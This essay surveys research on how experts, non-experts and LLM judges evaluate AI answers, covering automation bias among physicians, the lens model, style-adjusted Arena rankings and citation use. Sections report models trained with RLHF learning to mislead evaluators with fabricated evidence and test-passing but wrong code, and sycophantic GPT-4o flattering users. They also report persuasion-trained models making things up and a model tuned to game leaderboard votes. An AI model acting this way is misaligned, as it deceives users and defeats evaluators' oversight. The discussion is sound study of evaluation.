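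Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is weak. The near-experts' figures come from 60 pairs of reports and the deep experts' from 75, so even the 11-point difference in agreement about relevance could easily be chance. The two stages also used different questions, and for the deep experts the researchers had to replace Elicit, an AI system on which the experts and the judge had often disagreed.

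In a follow-up experiment, researchers took 151 passages whose relevance an expert and the judge had disagreed about, and showed the expert the judge's verdict, with its reasoning where available. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer only about 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004). The p-value assumes that the 151 passages are independent, but they came from 20 questions and at most five people. Switching may also have been the right choice, since a near-expert can learn from a good explanation, but near-experts have less knowledge to help them resist a wrong one.

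### Paediatricians and lung specialists

Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, in which 32 paediatricians and 32 paediatric pulmonologists (children's lung specialists) in Türkiye rated ten ChatGPT answers to parents' questions about coughs. Everyone rated the same answers, which makes this a cleaner comparison than Hwang and colleagues'.

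The pulmonologists were more critical than the paediatricians. They rated the answers as less trustworthy (a median of 6.00 out of 10, against 7.15) and more dangerous (4.85 against 3.30), both medium-sized differences (r = 0.43 and 0.39). Pulmonologists said something was wrong with the answer in 99 of 320 judgments (31%), compared with 35 of 320 (11%) for paediatricians. The groups differed most on the question of how to stop a child from coughing at night, where the median danger rating was 8 among pulmonologists and 4 among paediatricians.

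Paediatricians treat coughing children all the time, so a grader can have relevant training and experience and still see far fewer problems than a specialist. But the study can't show that the specialists were right. Çağlar and colleagues used the pulmonologists' judgment as the benchmark, with no separate answer key, and didn't ask anyone to explain what was wrong. The specialists may have recognised more errors or applied a stricter standard. They also disagreed with one another, and only 13 of the 32 criticised the answer that drew the most complaints.

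### Doctors who receive faulty AI advice

Experts may also fail to use what they know because an AI has already offered an answer. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI, and researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

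Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), and it was 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone. The faulty advice had errors in only three of the six cases. If it did no harm in the other three, the difference in the cases with errors was about twice as large. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may be due to sound advice helping the first group rather than faulty advice misleading the second.

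Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI for reading mammograms. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

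In a study of skin disease, expertise seems to have given stronger protection against AI errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. When the AI was wrong and a language model explained its verdict, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead researcher's department.

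But the physicians' task was so hard that their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. A better comparison is with medical students, who followed wrong advice more often on the same task. The physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

Doctors can also approve an AI's output without noticing that something is missing. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024), ten Japanese physicians read patients' histories alongside an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and judged whether the right diagnosis was on the list. They were right in 87 of 100 judgments when it was listed, but in only 36 of 100 when it was missing. They could tell complete lists from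 incomplete ones to some extent (d′, the measure used earlier for readers of car articles, was about 1.13 − 0.36 = 0.77), but they were too ready to approve. They had three minutes per case and couldn't examine the patient, so some of the missing diagnoses may have been impossible to work out.

Experts may fail to recognise an AI's error even when they have evidence of it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have discovered from the treatment results that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

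### When experts disagree with one another

Researchers usually measure non-experts and LLM judges against experts, which is a problem if the experts disagree. In the first stage of Hwang and colleagues' study, two experts ranked the same reports on randomly assigned questions and agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. Agreement rises to 82.9% if ties are counted more leniently, so the experts often disagreed about whether one report was clearly better rather than about which one it was. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the two systems differed greatly in quality, but on 55.3% when comparing the two best systems. We should expect experts to agree less as AI systems improve and their answers become harder to tell apart.

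If the question is one of fact, disagreement means that somebody is wrong. Suppose that two experts answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts agree 75% of the time and do better than chance, each is right about 85% of the time. A grader who was always right would then match either expert on only about 85% of the questions and be marked wrong on the rest. Experts who trained together may also share misconceptions, so they could agree often and still be wrong.

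Experts can also disagree about what matters even when they agree about the facts. One of Hwang and colleagues' experts preferred reports that covered the topic and stayed on it, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Some of the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study wanted full technical detail, which others found wordy. Some liked it when the system responded that it didn't know, but this frustrated others who expected a definite answer. These experts can disagree without any of them being mistaken, so p has no meaning here.

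A rating often mixes the two kinds of disagreement. At least half of the 32 pulmonologists rated the danger of the answer about night-time coughing at 8 out of 10 or higher, but only 8 said that anything in it was wrong. Some must have thought it dangerous without finding an error, perhaps because it left out a warning they considered essential. We can't tell from the ratings whether a paediatrician who disagreed knew less about the risk or thought that parents didn't need the warning.

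Experts can apply different standards even to a question that sounds factual. In Xu and colleagues' study, three dermatologists scored how accurately the AI's explanations described the skin images, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). In another follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers checked whether citations fully supported 80 claims, and agreed with the LLM judge 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the researchers were stricter. Some may have spotted gaps in the evidence that the judge missed, while others may have interpreted "fully" more strictly.

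More evidence can settle a disagreement about which diagnosis is right, but not one about how much detail a reader should want. If developers combine the experts' overall preferences into a majority verdict, they treat both kinds of disagreement as noise. They may then train a model to follow the taste of whichever experts they happened to hire. Asking experts about errors and priorities separately would at least show which disagreements checking facts could resolve.

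### When the AI knows more than the expert

All of this assumes that the expert knows more than the AI, which is no longer true in many fields. AI already outperformed doctors on some tasks in 2024. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

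In the skin disease study, the primary care physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time with the AI's help. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, so the physicians would have done far better by copying it. Their resistance to bad advice looks less impressive because they didn't follow much of the good advice either.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors who specialise in the ear accepted an AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, less often than doctors still in training did. The professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a specialist's objection can be weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

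An expert in this position has to judge the AI partly by how plausible its explanation sounds or whether it cites a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians who answered questions and then saw an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was right about 88% of the time on the questions for which its own accuracy is reported. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no such support. The physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already found the AI convincing may have read its citations more generously.

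Physicians who always accepted the AI's answer might score even higher, but their approval would not show whether a particular answer was right. Training a model on such approvals would only teach it to repeat its existing answers. An expert's independent judgment is most useful where the AI is weak. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in the skin disease study, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unrelated. To use this advantage, a physician has to recognise that a case is atypical before the AI's answer makes it look ordinary.

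## When are surface checks good enough?

Checking content takes expert time, and experts miss errors too. In some settings, non-experts can save a lot of this work by judging an answer by how it looks, because people who are careful with their facts are often careful with their writing. Consumers who judged health and finance websites largely by design ranked them much as experts did, and students with good information skills could tell thorough Wikipedia articles from thin ones on unfamiliar topics.

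Scientific writing has offered a similar shortcut. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Among those with no sign of AI help, journals and conferences were more likely to publish the ones with longer words and sentences. Authors who can describe a finding precisely have often spent years on it, so an outsider could have used the writing as a rough guide to the work, even though long words don't improve research.

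How well this works depends on how closely presentation and content go together, and psychologists have an equation for that.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people use observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of forecasting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall, which are useful but fallible cues. For an AI answer, the quality of the content is what can't be observed directly, and the cues are surface features such as length, formatting and confident tone.

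To apply the model, researchers need a set of answers with quality scores from experts and ratings from the judge they want to study. They fit two regressions on the same surface features, one to predict the quality scores and the other to predict the judge's ratings. The lens model equation combines the results:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the quality of the answers.
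- R_e measures how well the surface features predict quality.
- R_s measures how well the same features predict the judge's ratings, so it is high for a judge who relies on them consistently.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high if the judge gives each feature about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between the parts of quality and of the ratings that the surface features don't explain.

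C measures what the judge picks up beyond the surface features. A mechanic who marks down a polished reply because the turbos are in the wrong order adds to C. Someone who knows nothing about engines will usually have a C near zero, although they might notice if the reply contradicted itself. C also includes any useful surface feature the researchers forgot to measure, so it isn't a pure measure of domain expertise.

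In this invented example, two judges both have G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.8, but one uses only surface features (C = 0) and the other also picks up a good deal of content (C = 0.6). If R_e is 0.7, the first judge's achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. The second judge gains another 0.6 × 0.71 × 0.6, or 0.26, and reaches 0.76. The table also shows what happens if surface features almost stop predicting quality. The percentages show how often each judge would prefer the better of two randomly chosen answers, assuming ratings and quality follow a bell curve.

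| Judge | Surface features predict quality well (R_e = 0.7) | Surface features barely predict quality (R_e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only surface features (C = 0) | 0.50 (67%) | 0.07 (52%) |
| Also picks up content (C = 0.6) | 0.76 (78%) | 0.43 (64%) |

In the first column, the surface-only judge is right two times out of three. That may be good enough for choosing which of two recipes to try, but not for choosing a dose of medicine. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* found an average achievement of 0.42 across 29 studies and 1,032 people in fields such as medicine and business, so an achievement of 0.50 is respectable by human standards.

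In the second column, the surface-only judge is close to guessing. Teaching the judge what surface features mean would not help much, because it can only raise G and R_s, and a judge with C = 0 cannot exceed R_e. The judge may not notice the problem, since the answers look as good as before.

### Polished papers with weaker reviews

Kusumegi and colleagues found that one surface feature, complex writing, changed from a good sign to a bad one in AI-assisted papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, and used software to estimate from each abstract whether it had been written with AI. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked which ones a journal or conference had published. Among the AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to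 a machine-learning conference.

In the lens model, a reversal like this makes G negative, because R_e can't fall below zero. A judge who kept rewarding complex writing would do worse than one who picked papers at random.

The study can't show that AI caused the reversal. The software misses heavily edited AI text, and researchers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Publication and review scores are also imperfect measures of merit. Trained fiction writers marked down excerpts that sounded like AI, and if scientific reviewers do the same, the most AI-sounding papers would get worse reviews even if the research was sound. The results do show that complex writing no longer predicts reviewers' verdicts the way it used to. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy reviewers will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would replace a surface check with a source check.

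### Copying the style without the knowledge

Training can give a language model the writing style of a more knowledgeable model without its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT, using its answers to a wide range of requests. Then 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's, without being told which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

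Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. On questions that Wikipedia can answer, ChatGPT scored 31. The larger of two models called LLaMA scored 20 before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterwards. Its style, however, became almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's:

| Feature | Before imitation | After imitation | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
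| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

When asked how two methods of training AI differ, the imitation model gave an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitation model's answer completely inaccurate.

The 70% figure includes ties, and for many everyday requests the imitation may really have been as good, so the workers didn't necessarily miss errors in 70% of the answers. The imitation had become much better at following instructions. The researchers had removed coding requests because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. But as the researchers added more training data, the workers' ratings stayed level while factual scores fell or stayed flat, so the declines didn't show up in the ratings.

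These models are now very old, and they learned by copying rather than from human ratings. So the experiment shows that training can separate style from knowledge, but it doesn't show whether training on human approval does.

### Does training on approval make surface features less useful?

In theory, surface checks should become less reliable when models are trained to pass them. If graders prefer answers with an assertive tone, RLHF will teach a model to sound assertive whether it is right or wrong, and its tone will then be a poor guide to its accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it as a means of control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) quotes the law in a critique of AI rankings.

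*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question, which measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the story questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on votes from Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, since their evaluators usually relied on a few such tests.

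The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
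|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more correct, but they made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on each answer as before, so they hadn't become careless.

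Running a program checks its content, not just its surface features, but training made this partial check less reliable too, because the models learned to pass simple tests without solving the whole problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A problem with the evidence

The story experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480 during training. They estimate that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.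 When the three researchers repeated the original training with Arena votes, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer, and this time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Accuracy hardly improved with the newer model and shortened stories, so access to the full story made a large difference. They reran only one of the three experiments and had no human evaluators. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It had also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read.

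The critics agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. They are probably right. Its figures are better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward can work out the answer. This can still happen in real training, where a grader who knows nothing about engines is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the story. Current models know the right answer far more often than the models in the experiment did, so the effect is probably strongest on questions near the limit of their knowledge.

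### What later studies found

Later studies also found that ratings can rise while answers become more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including empty rhetoric and claims without evidence. On a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, ranging from about 4% for selectively true statements to 10% for vague "weasel words". A misleading answer isn't always false, so these figures don't measure how much harder errors became to spot.

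*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested a more extreme kind of training that rewarded models only for changing people's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour, such as making things up, increased substantially. The study attributes this to the reward favouring whatever methods changed beliefs most, honest or not. Using better starting models, giving explicit guidance on persuasion strategies and including honesty in the reward together made the models both better behaved and more persuasive. Training a model to be convincing doesn't have to make it dishonest, if the reward also depends on how it convinces people.

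Approval training is one reason surface features may predict less than they used to. Another is that if every answer is fluent and well organised, a judge has little variation to use. If 96 of 100 polished answers are correct, a judge can't use polish to find the four that are wrong.

### Why OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a model update that users had seemed to like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. The model flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

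OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

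OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the general mechanism and sets out conditions under which preference data can bias a reward model and then change a model's behaviour.

The experts who objected were specialists in how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not in the subjects users asked about. Most of their concerns were about tone and style, so they found a warning sign in features anyone could see. Surface checks can be useful if the judge knows what a feature means. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over problems like this even when user trials look good.

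### Adjusting rankings for length and style

Companies that rank models by people's votes can't withdraw the votes, but they can estimate how much style influenced them. Arena and many others use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, based on which models it beats:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

In 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the ranking, added terms for style:

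log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁·(difference in length) + γ₂·(difference in headings) + γ₃·(difference in bold text) + γ₄·(difference in lists)

Each γ is the weight voters give to a feature, estimated from the same votes as the strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) divides the difference in a feature between two answers by the feature's total across both, because an extra 20 tokens barely matter to a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one.

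Length had by far the largest weight (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the features are scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against one from an equally strong model. This advantage is modest, but many models were close together, so adjusting for style moved some of them a long way. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

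Arena later tried adjusting for emojis and tone too. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and adjusting for this lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok-3. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 Arena has also corrected for two biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One favours the answer on the left, and the other favours models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Another public ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

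Adjusting for length and formatting doesn't remove the effect of charm unless someone measures charm too, and developers have an incentive to exploit whatever the adjustment misses. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the ranking that it had customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

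### What an adjustment can't add

Suppose two models answer the twin-turbo question with the same length, tone and format, but only one puts the turbos in the right order. The answers don't differ in style, so adjusting for style changes nothing. Voters who know nothing about engines will split about evenly. A million such votes would measure that split very precisely but wouldn't show which answer is right.

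The lens model shows more generally when an adjustment helps. If it removes everything that surface features explain from a judge's ratings, the correlation between the remainder and quality is:

adjusted achievement = C·√(1−R_e²)

For the two invented judges, this gives:

| Judge | R_e = 0.7, before | R_e = 0.7, after | R_e = 0.1, before | R_e = 0.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only surface features (C = 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
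| Also picks up content (C = 0.6) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The adjustment helps only the judge who picks up content, and only when surface features have almost stopped predicting quality and are mostly a distraction. When surface features do predict quality, the adjustment removes useful information and makes both judges worse. After the adjustment, the judge who relies only on surface features has no information left. Arena's adjustment is milder, since it covers only a few features and is meant to rank models, not single answers, but it too can only use what voters noticed.

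To find errors that voters miss, a ranking needs another source of evidence, such as automated fact-checks. For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, Arena now uses signs such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. A download is only weak evidence that a file is correct. In October 2026, Arena also introduced an index that covers what the agent did as well as how people reacted to it, and counts failures such as taking unauthorised actions.

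### Isn't good style part of quality?

Surface checks are often good enough, because an answer that its reader can't follow is a bad answer, even if every sentence is true. Explaining each step makes the answer to a reasoning problem longer and better, so adjusting for length may penalise a model for being thorough. LMSYS raises this problem and warns that its analysis is observational. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

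Tone can matter for similar reasons. In Arena's votes, answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The right style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on AI search differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

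The objection is a good reason not to treat an adjusted ranking as the true one, but it doesn't make style a substitute for accuracy. R_e depends on what we mean by quality. Surface features provide most of the information we need to judge whether an answer is easy to read, and ordinary readers can assess them well. But these features may be almost no help in judging whether the answer is true.

Developers can measure whether surface checks are good enough for a particular use by having experts check a random sample of answers, then seeing how well surface features predict the experts' verdicts. If the features predict the verdicts well and mistakes would do little harm, non-experts could judge the rest. The sample should be large enough to include rare but serious errors, which might look no different from minor ones. Developers would also need to repeat the test whenever they retrain the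 model, because the training may have rewarded the features that non-experts rely on.

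## Do citations, search and displayed evidence help non-experts check content?

Someone who doesn't know whether an answer is right can look for evidence elsewhere. Citations, search engines and automatic fact-checkers are supposed to make this easier. They could lead a non-expert to check content by comparing the answer with evidence, but they could also become more surface features to judge an answer by. This happened with the students who valued references but didn't notice that the references given for comets were about the pope.

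### Leaving the page to investigate it

Professional fact-checkers are good at judging websites on subjects outside their own field. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, while the American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

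All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. On a scale from 0 to 2, fact-checkers' conclusions about the College scored an average of 2.0, compared with 0.7 for historians and 0.16 for students.

The fact-checkers did better because they left the page sooner, after about half a minute on average, and searched for information about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading. One fact-checker left after eight seconds and learned from Wikipedia why the College had been founded. The fact-checker then returned to the article and recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as a possible objection to programmes that protect gay students.

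Eight of the ten historians also left the page, after about a minute and a half on average, but most never investigated the organisation behind it. Seven historians commented on the article's references, usually as a reason to trust it. Two said that every reference was to an academic or professional journal, but four of the ten references were to other sources, including news blogs and an online dictionary.

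In another task, participants investigated a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. A public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries had set up the supposedly non-partisan institute that owned the site. Every fact-checker traced the site to the firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students. Some historians tried to search but didn't know how. One typed the site's name with a space in the wrong place and got a page of results from the organisation behind the site.

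Wineburg and McGrew's study is good evidence that skill in evaluating information is separate from domain expertise. The fact-checkers worked in news and politics, not medicine, and they did better than historians, whose work involves questioning sources. They weren't complete outsiders, though, because their work includes checking political groups with misleading names. People also scored higher for finding out who was behind a site, which is what lateral reading is designed to do. The study didn't test whether fact-checkers would notice a false sentence in an article from a reputable organisation.

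### Can people learn to do this?

A few lessons in lateral reading can help students check websites, but their skills remain limited. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial with about 500 high-school students in an American city. All took their usual government course, and half also had six 50-minute lessons on methods such as lateral reading. By the end of the semester, the students who had the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but they still earned only half of the possible points. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online college course, notes that earlier classroom teaching had also improved the skills of school and college students.

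Searching without such training can make people more likely to believe false information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to rate the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that, in a test with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. Four further experiments gave consistent results. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages, so people who search still have to judge the evidence they find.

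### What lateral reading can do for an AI answer

Lateral reading is mainly a check of the source. The Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* explains that the programme taught students to "vet the messenger" rather than focus only on the message. This works for a website because other people have written about its owner's history. An AI answer is usually new, so nobody has reviewed it. A user can look up the chatbot's reputation, but that doesn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

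The method is more useful for the sources that an answer cites. Someone who knows nothing about engines could search for the Norvane Institute, which the twin-turbo reply cites as its authority on fuel, find no trace of it, and have good reason to doubt the claim. But that search wouldn't help them check the order of the turbos, for which the reply cites no source. They would have to look that up directly, and the results of non-experts who took the GPQA test with full web access show how little this can help with a hard question.

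### Citations that people rarely check

Citations save readers the trouble of finding a source, but few people seem to use them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw either zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were either web pages a search engine had found for that answer or random pages from other participants' questions.

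Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with none, which could easily be chance.

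People checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. This overstates how much they read, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. Trust was lower when people checked. Some may have lost trust when they saw an irrelevant address, but Ding and colleagues suggest that people check when they already have doubts. The study can't separate these explanations. Seeing a random citation didn't measurably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

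A much larger study of real users also suggests that people respond more to the number of citations than to what the cited pages say. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI models that can search the web. They analysed the votes with the kind of equation that Arena uses to adjust for style, and found that answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to.

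| What the cited page does | Weight in people's votes |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some irrelevant citations would have been hard to recognise because the source covered a related topic or the answer had changed a detail from it. The figures don't prove that the citations themselves won votes, because longer answers tend to have more citations of every kind and voters also liked longer answers. To test this, researchers would have to add irrelevant citations to some answers without changing the text, as Ding and colleagues did with smaller numbers.

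Voters did respond to which sources an answer cited. Answers won less often when they cited Wikipedia and more often when they cited technology sites, blogs and social media. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and found that Wikipedia was often too general or out of date for the question, such as one about recent sports news. Some voters may therefore have noticed whether a source suited their question, even if they didn't read it.

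### Automatic advice about what to trust

A computer could instead check the text and tell people how much to trust it. In two experiments in his dissertation, Lucassen tested how students respond to such advice on Wikipedia. In the first, 72 students rated their trust in eight articles on a scale of 1 to 7. Six of the articles had a star rating, which supposedly came from about 90 earlier visitors, from simple rules (more words, references and pictures are better) or from an "adaptive neural network". None of these systems existed, and the researchers made the ratings high or low regardless of the article's quality.

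| Supposed basis of the rating | Trust after a high rating | Trust after a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier visitors' votes | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Simple rules | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Neural network | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Without a rating, average trust was 5.1. The neural network's advice significantly changed trust in both directions, although nobody had explained how the network worked. One student assumed that the advice was based on what the authors had written before, and another that it was based on how long they had been active. Students trusted the simple rules least, and many objected that length and pictures are weak indicators of credibility. Students in the earlier think-aloud studies had used the same features when they judged articles themselves.

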